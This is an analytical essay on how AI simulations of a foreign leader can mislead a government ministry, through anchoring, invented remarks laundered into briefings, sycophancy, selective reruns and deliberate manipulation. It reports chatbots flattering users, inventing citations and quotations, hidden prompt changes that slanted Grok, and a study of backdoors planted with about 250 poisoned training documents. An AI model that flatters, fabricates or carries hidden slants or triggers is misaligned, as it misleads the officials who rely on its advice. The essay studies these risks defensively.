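Repeating the simulation helps at first. A single run gives only one answer about whether Verel will retaliate, while ten runs show that the model can give both. After about a hundred, further runs add almost nothing except a narrower margin of error, which makes the result look more impressive. After 1,000 runs, a briefing can truthfully give a figure of 80 per cent, plus or minus 2.5 points, that is still 30 points away from the real chance that Verel will retaliate.

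The margin of error shows how precisely the thousand runs estimate the model's typical answer, not whether that answer is right. Pollsters who interview 1,000 voters draw them from the population whose opinion they want to know, so a larger sample brings them closer to it. The thousand runs are drawn from the answers that one model would give to one prompt. If the persona file omits the empty grain stores, every run omits them. If the model leans towards diplomacy whatever its persona, as Mistral 7B did in the Snow Globe tests, averaging a thousand runs won't remove that leaning.

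The ministry may not discover the mistake from what happens either. If the true chance of retaliation is 50 per cent, Verel will retaliate half the time, and whenever he does, the 80 per cent forecast will look good. The ministry may then trust the next count more.

Officials can make the same mistake with a panel of simulated advisers. If k advisers make errors of similar size, and the correlation between any two advisers' errors is r, then their average is only as reliable as that of a smaller number of independent advisers:

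equivalent independent advisers = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Six independent advisers have an r of 0 and count as six. With an r of 0.8, they count as 6/5, or 1.2. The 0.8 is only an illustration, since nobody has measured r for Snow Globe's personas, but there is good reason to expect advisers that run on one model to share errors. The personas in the April game gave distinctive advice, but distinctive advice can rest on the same information. The Pacifist and the Aggressor would disagree about what to do in Karvia, but their facts about the country would come from the same model. If the model made up a pipeline, both might base their advice on it, one proposing to protect it and the other to bomb it.

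## How can an invented opinion steer a decision?

A minister who has a low opinion of the simulated Tomas Verel may still start from its figure when she estimates the chance of retaliation. Months later, officials who have never heard of the simulation may come across its made-up remark about the Karvian generals.

### The pull of a first number

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the classic anchoring experiment in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel numbered from 0 to 100, rigged to stop at 10 or 65, and asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below that number, and what the percentage was. People who saw 10 estimated 25 per cent and people who saw 65 estimated 45 per cent (recounted in Collins 2025, *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*), even though they had every reason to think the number was random.

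Karen Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995) later measured such effects with an anchoring index:

anchoring index = (average estimate after the high anchor − average estimate after the low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

The index is 0 if the anchor has no effect and 1 if the estimates end up as far apart as the anchors. For the wheel it is 20/55, or about 0.36.

Suppose half the officials in a ministry read an estimate from the simulated Verel that the chance of retaliation is 80 per cent, and the other half read an estimate of 20 per cent. Two runs of the same persona file could produce these two figures. The officials then make their own estimates, which average 60 per cent in the first group and 36 per cent in the second. The index is (60 − 36) / (80 − 20), or 0.4.

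The same numbers fit a simple model of how people take advice, in which w is the weight they give to the simulation:

final estimate = (1 − w) × own estimate + w × simulation's estimate

If officials give the simulation's estimate a weight (w) of 0.4, those who would have said about 47 per cent on their own end up at 60 when the simulation's estimate is 80, and at 36 when it is 20. They have given their own judgement more weight than the simulation's, and could honestly say that they did not rely on it. But the 24-point difference between the two results might decide whether the ministry closes its ports.

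Collins objects that following advice is not a bias if people have reason to think the advice is accurate. This is right, and the weight that advice deserves depends on its errors. If the officials' errors and the simulation's are independent and neither leans in one direction, the best weight is:

w = (officials' typical error)² / ((officials' typical error)² + (simulation's typical error)²)

If both typically miss by 20 points, the officials should give the simulation a weight of 0.5. If the simulation misses by 40 and the other still misses by 20, the weight should be 0.2. If the simulation's figure has nothing to do with Verel, the weight should be 0. An index of 0.4 could therefore be too high or too low.

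Collins also argues that people usually give accurate machines too little weight. He cites a review of 106 studies in which people working with AI usually did worse than the better of the two working alone. This is a good argument for using a well-tested forecasting system, but a much weaker one for using a leader simulation with no published record, because nobody can work out how much weight the simulation deserves.

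### Experts and warnings

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) measured how far AI estimates pull medical professionals. In the study, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, while seeing an AI system's estimate. When the researchers fitted a weighted average to the results, the experts' earlier estimates had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had 0.44. A ten-second countdown raised the AI's weight from 0.41 to 0.48.

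More experienced participants relied on the AI less, but its poor estimates still swayed them, though less strongly. In 38 of 560 cases, an expert's estimate moved from the right side of a clinical threshold to the wrong side, in line with the AI's. In 29 cases, the AI corrected an expert who had been wrong, and on average it reduced the experts' errors.

The weight of 0.44 probably overstates the anchoring, because the study had no control group that made second estimates without AI. Looking at an image again might have brought the experts closer to the truth, and so closer to a good AI estimate, even without AI. This doesn't explain as well why they also moved toward poor estimates. The AI was an image-recognition program, not a persona, so the finding applies to simulated leaders only by analogy. The experts could also check the AI's figure against the image, whereas officials have less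 evidence for checking a simulated leader's opinion.

In an experiment reported by The Transmitter, people wrote essays on contentious subjects such as the death penalty while an AI offered biased suggestions for completing their sentences. The writers' attitudes shifted towards the AI's position even when the researchers had warned them beforehand, and explaining the bias afterwards did not undo the shift. Most writers found the suggestions reasonable and balanced. Timothy Wilson and colleagues found something similar with numerical anchors in *A New Look at Anchoring Effects* (1996). Knowledge of the subject made people less susceptible to the anchors, but warning them did little.

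An invented opinion may influence a decision even more when it comes with reasons. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025), people who estimated sale prices with an AI's help tended to stay closer to its estimate when it came with a common type of explanation, which shows how much each feature of the item contributed to the prediction. A simulated leader gives reasons for almost everything, and these are less trustworthy than that kind of explanation because the model may have invented them too.

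### How an invented remark loses its label

In one run, the simulated Verel threatened to close the Ostra pipeline and added that his generals had been urging him to do so since the spring. Nothing in his persona file supported the remark, but it could still pass through a ministry as follows.

| Document | Wording |
|---|---|
| Chat log | "My generals have urged this since the spring." |
| Analyst's note | The simulated Verel claimed that his generals have urged a pipeline closure since the spring. |
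| Summary for the head of department | Verel's generals have reportedly urged a pipeline closure since the spring. |
| Minister's briefing | Karvia's generals have been pressing for a pipeline closure since the spring. |
| Updated persona file | According to a ministry briefing, Verel's generals want to close the pipeline. |

The word "simulated" can disappear without anyone in this chain lying, because each writer shortens the sentence for a busier reader and it is an easy word to cut. When the analyst next questions the simulation, it repeats the claim and can cite a genuine ministry document. If the ministry has shared the briefing with an ally, the ally's own report on Karvia may also contain the claim. The analyst then seems to have three sources, but all three come from one made-up sentence. Intelligence analysts call this circular reporting.

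Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how much false certainty this can create:

final odds = starting odds × L^k

Suppose the analyst begins with even odds that the generals want the closure, and a report that they want it is twice as likely if they do as if they don't. One report raises the odds to 2 to 1, a probability of 67 per cent, and three independent reports raise them to 8 to 1, or 89 per cent. But if all three repeat something the model made up, they provide no evidence and the odds should still be even.

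Readers can forget that an opinion was simulated even if the documents still label it. In 1951, Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss published an experiment in which students read identical articles credited to either a trustworthy or an untrustworthy source. The trustworthy source changed more opinions at first, but four weeks later the difference had disappeared. In a 2004 review of later research, Tarcan Kumkale and Dolores Albarracín found that delayed persuasion by untrustworthy sources depended on the conditions and was stronger when people learned about the source only after reading the message. A footnote that identifies the simulation may therefore work less well than a label at the top of the page.

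There is no public record of a simulated leader's remark passing from a simulation into an official decision, though an invented legal claim like the one in the NATO war game could easily start that process. But invented sources have reached official papers. In 2025, Australia's employment department published a review of an automated system for penalising jobseekers. It had commissioned the review from the consultancy Deloitte for about 440,000 Australian dollars. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, found that the review cited works that did not exist and attributed a quotation to a judge's ruling that did not contain it. Deloitte issued a corrected version disclosing that it had used GPT-4o, and agreed to repay part of the fee. The department said the recommendations had not changed.

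In May 2025 the White House published the *Make America Healthy Again* report on children's health. Journalists at the news site NOTUS found seven references to studies that did not appear to exist, and the epidemiologist Katherine Keyes told them she had not written the paper listed under her name. The Washington Post then found traces of OpenAI's software in some of the links. The White House blamed formatting problems and issued a corrected report, but did not confirm that anyone had used AI.

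Neither case involved a persona simulation. The judge's quotation is the closest parallel, because it lent a real person's authority to words that person never used. In both cases outsiders found the errors after publication, even though the writers had time to check and a strong interest in doing so. The outsiders could also search for the missing works. An invented opinion is harder to catch because no catalogue records what Karvian generals think, and outsiders can't read a secret briefing.

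Agreement between offices can mislead even when neither has copied the other. AlgorithmWatch warns that if many officials ask chatbots similar questions, the answers may converge and look like a consensus. It also suggests that chatbots may have influenced the American tariffs of April 2025, though it admits it can't prove this. Observers worked out a formula that would produce the tariff rates, and several chatbots gave that formula when asked how to solve trade deficits. Officials could have thought of such a simple formula themselves, so the match is weak evidence that they used a chatbot. But it does show that different chatbots can give the same answer to a policy question, so two ministries that simulate Verel with the same model should certainly not count their matching answers as two independent opinions.

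### The leader's own views coming back

A simulation may also repeat what its user already believes. In *What Happens When AI Is the President’s Advisor?*, Keren Yarhi-Milo (2026), a political scientist who has studied how leaders judge their adversaries, warns that AI could amplify leaders' biases, "handing them back their own assumptions with the authority of objective analysis". She is writing about AI advice in general, and warns both that the advice will lean towards the leader's view and that the leader will take it for an independent judgement.

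Her earlier book *Knowing the Adversary* (2014) suggests why a simulated counterpart may be especially risky. She found that leaders judging a rival's intentions relied heavily on vivid impressions, such as those from personal meetings, while their intelligence services paid more attention to military capabilities. A conversation with a simulated president could leave a similarly vivid impression without a real meeting. This is a plausible extension of her research, but nobody has tested it on heads of government.

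There is good evidence that chatbots lean towards their users' views. In a study published in Science in 2026, Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 language models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when those actions involved deception or harm. They also ran three experiments with about 2,400 people, some of whom talked to a chatbot about real quarrels in their own lives. In *AI Chatbots and Trust*, the security expert Bruce Schneier notes that a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot made people less willing to take responsibility. They also became more convinced they were right and preferred the flattering answers.

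Foreign policy differs from quarrels with friends and partners, but even a persona with a hostile role can flatter a minister by confirming her theory while insulting her. If she believes that Karvia is bluffing, a simulated Verel who blusters and then gives way will please her more than a polite one who refuses to move.

AlgorithmWatch found a similar effect in a task closer to government work. It asked a model to reply to two emails seeking an evidence-based view on AI regulation, one from the office of the centre-left German politician Saskia Esken and the other from the office of the centre-right Friedrich Merz. Each email also stated that side's concerns. The reply to Esken's office said that the evidence favoured strong regulation, while the reply to Merz's office said that it favoured caution. Both gave their confidence as "medium". The reversal did not occur in every test, and the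 model sometimes identified the question as loaded. But a minister who receives only one reply cannot tell whether the other side would have received the opposite advice.

A persona simulation can also repeat a number from the question in its answer. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) measured the anchoring index of a single model, gpt-oss-120B, while varying how agreeable a persona it played. The index was 0 on general-knowledge questions whose answers the model knew, but between 0.90 and 1.01 on questions about invented quantities, where the model returned the anchor from the question almost unchanged. The comparable human figure is about 0.49. This is direct evidence about a persona simulation, and it suggests that making the persona disagreeable offers little protection against anchoring.

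A question about Verel's next move is more like a question about an invented quantity than one about general knowledge. Suppose the minister writes that she puts the chance of retaliation at 70 per cent, and the simulated Verel gives the same figure. Her officials, who would have said 47 per cent, give the simulation's answer a weight of 0.4 and raise their estimate to 56. The minister's guess has moved her department by nine percentage points, and she may see the new estimate as support for her guess.

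That example assumes other models behave like gpt-oss-120B, which is uncertain. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) shows how a study's conclusion about anchoring can change with the choice of model, prompt, anchor, question and method of handling outliers. It combined these choices into 2,430 set-ups, using nine models.

A chatbot that states only true facts can still mislead through its choice of facts. United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* describes a mathematical model by Kartik Chandra of MIT and colleagues, in which a perfectly rational user can become confident of something false by talking to a sycophantic chatbot. They found that this could still happen if the chatbot never made anything up or if the user knew that it might be sycophantic. Suppose there are ten true facts about Verel, five of which suggest that he will retaliate and five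 that he won't, and each shifts the odds by a factor of 1.5. Together they cancel out. A minister who expects retaliation and hears only the five that agree with her will reach odds of 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1, a probability of 88 per cent. To correct for this, she would have to know how strongly the chatbot favours facts that agree with her.

The wording of a prompt affects the answer. According to Fortune (2026), researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute found that chatbots were less sycophantic when a user's statement was rephrased as a question. Schneier told a Harvard panel that overconfident and obsequious answers result from companies' decisions and are not inherent in the technology (Harvard Gazette, *Worried about how AI may affect foreign policy?*, 2026). If he is right, developers could reduce the problem, but they have a reason not to, because users prefer flattery.

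Yarhi-Milo's second claim, that leaders will mistake an echo of their own view for independent analysis, rests more on argument than on experiments with leaders. TechTarget describes how this might happen in a company. A chief executive tells a chatbot their tentative preference, and the chatbot adds supporting arguments, removes inconsistencies and returns a polished recommendation. The result looks like analysis partly because the chatbot has removed the executive's signs of doubt.

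Public examples of leaders consulting chatbots include too little detail to test the claim. *Trump and AI*, a newsletter post by Hohmann that is highly critical of the president, quotes an AFP report about one case. In December 2025, Donald Trump reportedly asked the chatbot Grok how Venezuelans might react if American forces captured Nicolás Maduro. Grok reportedly answered that many would welcome his downfall. American forces seized Maduro weeks later, but AFP noted that no evidence had emerged that the chatbot determined the operation. Asking a chatbot how a foreign public would react is close to asking it to simulate that public. Whether the answer echoed the president's own view would depend partly on his wording, which the report does not give.

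### When the bias grows

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot (2024) used experiments with 1,401 participants to study how biases pass back and forth between people and AI. In one experiment, people looked briefly at groups of faces and judged whether the faces were sadder or happier on average. They chose "sadder" about 53 per cent of the time, a slight bias. A neural network trained on their answers chose it about 65 per cent of the time.

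A program trained to give the most likely answer can enlarge a small bias. If people call an ambiguous picture sad 53 per cent of the time, "sad" is always the better guess, so the program can end up giving that answer every time.

New participants then did the task with the biased network. When its answer differed from theirs, they changed their answer in about a third of cases, compared with about a tenth when the differing answer came from another person. Over time, the share of their own first answers that were "sadder" also rose from about 50 per cent to about 56 per cent. Bias did not grow in the same way when people interacted with each other. An accurate AI improved people's judgements.

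These tasks had little to do with foreign policy, and the network was not simulating a person. The loop also depended on training the network on people's answers, whereas a ministry's chatbot does not normally learn from each conversation. But a ministry could create a similar loop through retrieval by repeatedly adding its own briefings to the documents the simulated Verel draws on. The simulation would then increasingly reflect what the ministry already believed about him.

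### Simulated dissent

An operator can counter a flattering simulation by setting up one that disagrees, which is just as easy to do. The Snow Globe project offered its players both a Pacifist and an Aggressor. A simulated critic might widen a debate, but it might also let a leader claim to have heard the objections without facing the people who hold them.

Leaders have heard out real advisers' objections without letting them change the decision. George Ball, a senior American diplomat in the 1960s, opposed escalation in Vietnam. James Thomson, who worked in the same administration, described in *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (1968) how his colleagues made Ball their in-house devil's advocate. They invited him to state his case from time to time, felt that they had given it a fair hearing, and carried on. Ball resigned in 1966, but a leader who uses a simulated critic does not risk a resignation.

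Research on human groups suggests that acted disagreement is less useful than real disagreement. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers found that groups with a genuine dissenter came up with more and better solutions than groups with a devil's advocate, someone assigned to argue against the group. The difference held even when the devil's advocate actually believed the view they were arguing. In related work, Nemeth and colleagues found that devil's advocates tended to prompt people to think of more arguments for the position they already held.

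One reason may be that when a real adviser objects, the fact that she objects is itself evidence about the plan, apart from the argument she makes. Suppose she objects to 30 per cent of bad plans and 10 per cent of good ones. Her objection then triples the odds that a plan is bad. A simulated critic told to object will object to every plan, so the leader can learn only from the content of its objection.

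The content of an invented opinion may still be useful. Charles Schwenk's 1990 review of experiments found that devil's advocacy led to better decisions than relying on an expert's recommendation alone, so acted dissent can be better than none. Chun-Wei Chiang and colleagues (2024) tested language models as devil's advocates in groups that received recommendations from another AI. A model that argued against the recommendation showed some promise in helping groups judge when to follow it. This study is closer to simulated dissent than the experiments Schwenk reviewed, but its groups were not governments and no leader's approval was at stake.

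The best argument for a simulated critic is that staff are often afraid to speak. Before the failed American-backed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961, the historian Arthur Schlesinger sent President Kennedy written objections but said little in the decisive meetings, and later reproached himself for it. A simulated critic has no career to protect, and a minister can question it in private without losing face. A junior official can also raise an awkward point by asking what the minister thinks of the simulation's objection. Ministers might then hear some real dissent that staff would otherwise have kept to themselves.

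This works only if the minister still wants to hear from the staff. South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, instead used a chatbot to answer his critics. According to The Business Times' *AI won’t replace the president. It might govern our decisions*, they had argued that inviting officials from two investigative bodies to a cabinet meeting could undermine their independence. Lee replied on social media that he had checked with Google's Gemini. The public outcry shows that such a reply does not automatically silence critics, but people outside a closed meeting cannot object in the same way. Gemini was not playing a persona, but a leader could cite a simulated constitutional lawyer for the same purpose.

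A model that summarises or rates objections may also undervalue the most telling ones. AlgorithmWatch had a model rate an argument for nuclear power, changing only its source. The argument scored 0.78 out of 1 when attributed to a university's economic institute but 0.58 when attributed to the Swiss Energy Foundation, which opposes nuclear power. The model treated the argument as implausible coming from the foundation. A human reader might reasonably conclude instead that an argument must be strong if it has persuaded an opponent. Similarly, a general's objection to a war deserves particular attention, but the model might give the objection a low rating because it is out of character. These were small tests, and other models may behave differently.

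A simulated critic also lacks what staff know but have not written down. For example, it cannot warn the minister that the only source on Verel's finance minister has stopped answering calls unless the analyst who knows this has put it in the file. It can point out that Verel might retaliate, but any careful reader of his file could do the same.

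## Who can change what a simulated adviser says?

An invented opinion can mislead a ministry even if nobody intends it to. But several people can also influence the answers a minister reads, and some of them may prefer one answer to another. In the ministry that simulates Tomas Verel, one company trained the model and another adapted it. An official wrote Verel's persona file, and an aide asked the minister's question and brought back a transcript. Strangers can add to the public record about Verel, and Verel himself can choose his words with the simulation in mind.

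Almost no published research examines deliberate manipulation of persona simulations. Most of the evidence comes from ordinary chatbots, and whether it applies to simulated advisers depends on how closely the chatbot's task resembled advising.

### The developer

The developer chooses the training text, decides which requests the model should refuse, and shapes the default character that shows through its personas. If a ministry uses the model over the internet, the developer can usually replace it with a new version. A refusal is easier to notice than a leaning in the persona's answers. If the simulated Verel seems mild, an analyst can't tell whether the mildness comes from his file or from the model's training unless the ministry gives the same file to another company's model and compares the answers.

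Public policy openly sets some of a model's leanings. Chinese rules from 2023 require generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values". In 2025 the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek repeated misleading official Chinese narratives about four times as often as the American models it tested. The centre belongs to a rival government and chose the comparison, so the figure calls for some caution. Still, a foreign ministry that used such a model to simulate Xi Jinping would be relying on a simulation made under rules that Xi's own government wrote. There is no public evidence that a developer has secretly slanted a model to steer a particular government decision.

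### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A dispute over who sets an AI model's limits reached the American courts in 2026. In January the Pentagon asked Anthropic, an American company, to let it use the Claude model for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic would not allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. After talks broke down, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and in March the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, barred Anthropic from defence contracts as a "supply chain risk" under two laws.

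The Pentagon argues that a supplier should have no say in military operations. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that the department wanted neither illegal mass surveillance of Americans nor weapons that operate without human involvement, WFMD reported. By that account, the dispute was about who decides. The acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, wrote in a post quoted by MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, has complained that Anthropic's terms also forbid battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which reposts an account of a CNBC interview. Most accounts of the case mention only two forbidden uses.

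Anthropic says that it has the right to refuse uses it considers unsafe and to say so publicly, and that the government punished it for doing so. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California largely agreed. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that she found the company had no backdoor access to models already deployed in national security systems, and that she said its technology was no riskier "than any other 'black box'" model.

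Lin's ruling covered only one of the two laws. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the ban under the other by two votes to one. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Judge Gregory Katsas as writing that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training". He concluded that the department could therefore reasonably fear that a defence system running on Claude would fail when needed. The government had shown that Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. According to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority did not think this law required a hostile motive. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant to stop sabotage by foreign adversaries, not to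 target an American company that openly builds in safety limits.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it, because the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and contracts, and the California ruling remains in force against the broader measures.

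None of this concerned persona simulations, and a simulated adviser is neither a surveillance programme nor a weapon. OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts bar mass domestic surveillance, the direction of autonomous weapons and "high-stakes automated decisions". Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI's principles describe the proper role of such companies as helping to inform decisions, which is what a simulated adviser does.

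The dispute is still relevant to simulated advisers because it was about limits that a developer had trained into a model. Anthropic had announced its limits, and a user who ran into one got a refusal. Similar training could make a simulated general slightly more cautious without producing a refusal. Lin's remark about black boxes also applies, because a government that changes supplier, or makes its supplier remove a limit, changes who can shape the model's advice but still can't see inside the model.

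### The contractor

A contractor may fine-tune the developer's model, write the program that searches the ministry's documents and add its own instructions. In 2023 the researcher David Rozado spent about 300 dollars fine-tuning one of OpenAI's models into "RightWingGPT", which gave conservative answers to political questionnaires that ChatGPT tended to answer from the left. Rozado announced the change, but a contractor could make one without telling the ministry. Fine-tuning leaves no written instructions to inspect, so the ministry would have to compare the adapted model with the original, which it can do only if its contract gives it access to both.

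The search program can bias the answers even if none of the text is slanted. If it ranks Verel's threats above his concessions, the simulated Verel will mostly threaten, even though every document behind the reply is genuine. A contractor might set the ranking this way by accident. It might also find that a decisive, quotable president makes a better demonstration for customers than one whose answers keep changing.

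No contractor is publicly known to have deliberately slanted a government's persona simulation. That is only mildly reassuring, because the CIA has not disclosed whether contractors worked on its leader chatbot.

### The operator

The operator can change the persona most easily, because the persona file and the system prompt are ordinary text. If the operator deletes the note that Verel listens to his finance minister, or adds a sentence saying that he despises compromise, the simulated president becomes more warlike in every later conversation. Users are very unlikely to notice the change from the replies alone, though those who can read the file may spot it in a minute.

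The clearest public example of tampering with instructions involves Grok, a chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI both develops and operates. On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about baseball and other unrelated subjects. xAI said that someone had bypassed its review process and made an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company did not name the person. It promised to publish the instructions, review changes more strictly and have staff monitor the answers around the clock.

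People noticed within hours because Grok raised the subject in unrelated conversations. If it had done so only when someone asked about South Africa, many users would probably have taken it for the chatbot's usual view. Publishing the instructions did not prevent the next failure. In July 2025 xAI changed them again, and Grok praised Hitler before the company withdrew the update.

### How far a hidden slant moves people

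Grok's case doesn't show whether anybody changed their mind. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* with 299 Americans, about half of them Democrats and half Republicans. Each participant talked to a version of GPT-3.5 that hidden instructions had made liberal, conservative or neutral. In one task, participants acted as a city mayor and divided leftover funds among four services. They then discussed their plan with the chatbot and submitted a final version. The table gives the two largest average changes, in percentage points of the budget.

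| Participants and chatbot | Education | Welfare | Public safety | Veterans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats with the conservative version | −5.7 | −2.7 | +3.0 | +5.5 |
| Republicans with the liberal version | +5.0 | +3.4 | −6.6 | −1.8 |

The last figure could be due to chance, but the others are unlikely to be. In a second task, participants gave opinions on obscure subjects such as the Lacey Act, a 1900 wildlife law. Their opinions moved towards the chatbot's slant in five of eight comparisons with the neutral version. In the other three, opinions often had little room to move, because participants already agreed or the neutral version had shifted them the same way.

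Only 54 per cent of the people who used a slanted chatbot recognised that it was biased, and their opinions shifted about as much as those of the people who didn't. This is weak evidence that noticing bias doesn't protect people, because the groups were small and participants judged the bias only afterwards. The slanted versions used much the same persuasive techniques as the neutral one and differed mainly in the topics they emphasised, such as security and the sacrifices of veterans in the conservative version. An operator could slant a simulated expert in the same way without making it say anything false.

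This experiment resembles consulting a simulated adviser, because standing instructions gave the chatbot a political character and the participants had a decision to make. But it used GPT-3.5, which is now old, the city was imaginary, and nobody measured whether the changes lasted.

Writing assistants produce similar shifts. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Those whose assistant favoured one side were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with that side, according to Waldron (2023) in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) reports the later autocomplete experiments, which involved 2,582 people. Most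 of them were unaware of the slant, and warnings did not help. The shift was about half a point on a scale from 1 to 5, according to *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, from the aggregator Particle.news.

The slanted assistants in these studies were meant to help with a task, and the effect can be larger when a developer's model is meant to persuade. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several leading models with people who persuade professionally or competitively. Its four experiments covered 18,978 typed conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

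Elite debaters, including four world champions, chose their own issues and were paid to research them for about eight hours. They moved opinions 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral subject did. The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did, and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did. When 43 of the debaters returned after practising against the AI that had beaten them, the AI still did better.

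The AI's advantage seems to come from quantity. It wrote about 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 in a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it lost its lead over the coached debaters and made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Inaccurate claims persuaded about as well as accurate ones. The share of false claims was almost unrelated to whether listeners felt their partner had made things up (a correlation of 0.05).

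Those listeners were paid survey participants talking to strangers, and the AI was not playing a named person. People who knew more about an issue were somewhat less susceptible to the AI's advantage, which should help a ministry's specialists. Among participants whom the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, but that does little to help a minister who has to decide about the ports by Friday.

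Much of the AI's persuasiveness in these experiments came from how much it said, so the short answers that Snow Globe's players seemed to prefer would make it less persuasive.

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that power may shift to whoever can afford the best AI systems or, if everyone has them, to the companies that decide which positions their models will argue for. The operator of a simulated adviser may also gain power, because the operator can tell the same persuasive model which side to take.

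### The aide who chooses the runs

An aide can't alter the model, but can decide what to ask it and which answers the minister sees. Officials have long steered decisions by choosing how to put the question. Henry Kissinger, who ran American foreign policy under two presidents, joked that officials like to offer a choice between nuclear war, present policy and surrender. A language model makes this easier to repeat, because an aide can try a dozen wordings in an afternoon. An aide who wants a moderate Verel may only have to add a middle option, which was enough to soften one model's choices in the CSIS tests.

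Choosing among runs requires even less skill. Let p be the share of runs that give the answer the aide wants, and n the number of runs. If the runs are independent, the chance that at least one gives that answer is:

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a single run gives the answer with probability p, the chance that all n runs fail to give it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Otherwise, the aide has a transcript to show. If the simulated Verel backs down in 5 per cent of runs, the chance that he does so at least once in 50 runs is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 per cent.

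| Share of runs with the wanted answer | 10 runs | 50 runs | 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 89% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 63% |

An aide can rerun the simulation to get a transcript supporting almost any policy that the simulated adviser has some chance of endorsing. Rewording the question can reduce the number of runs needed. If a new wording raises the share of supportive transcripts from 5 to 20 per cent, ten runs are nearly as likely to produce one as fifty were before.

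The aide's selection also removes most of the transcript's value as evidence. Suppose a good simulation answers "back down" in 20 per cent of runs if Verel really would back down and in 5 per cent if he would not. A minister who starts with even odds and sees one random run in which Verel backs down should multiply the odds by 20/5, or 4, which gives a probability of 80 per cent. If the aide instead ran the simulation 50 times to find such a transcript, the search would almost always succeed if Verel really would back down, and would succeed 92 per cent of the time if he would not. The same transcript should then raise the odds by a factor of only 1.08, to a probability of 52 per cent.

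The minister could not detect this from the transcript, because nobody has edited it. She would need a complete log to see the 49 runs she wasn't shown. Even an honest aide who expects Verel to back down may dismiss the first few defiant runs as malfunctions, try again and stop when the simulation seems to be working.

No public record shows an aide manipulating what a simulated leader says. Manipulation by aides may still be the most likely kind, because it requires no technical knowledge and ministers already depend on aides to choose what they read.

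### Outsiders

People with no access to the ministry can still try to alter the text a model is trained on or the documents it retrieves. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied the first route in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They planted training documents that gave a model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a certain trigger. The number of documents needed stayed roughly the same as the training text grew from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. Anthropic, which took part in the research, put the number at about 250 in its announcement. Developers had generally assumed that an attacker would need to control some percentage of the training text, which would make large models hard to attack.

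The largest model in the study had 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and leading commercial models are much bigger. Most of the backdoors had crude effects, such as making the model write gibberish. Changing a model's general predictions about a foreign president is a different task and might take far more text. However, the same pattern also appeared in fine-tuning, which matters to a ministry whose contractor trains a model on documents gathered from the web. A user would have no practical way to notice a backdoor unless they happened to use its trigger.

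Retrieval is easier to influence, because a planted page can affect an answer as soon as the search program finds it. In October 2026 a probably AI-generated video falsely accused James Talarico, a candidate for the American Senate, of misconduct. Researchers linked it to Storm-1516, a Russian group with a history of fake whistleblower videos. *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, by Jessica Brandt for the Council on Foreign Relations, describes tests by the monitoring company NewsGuard in which Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the claim the next morning. AI Overview cited pages that did not mention the accusation, so a user who followed the links could have caught the error.

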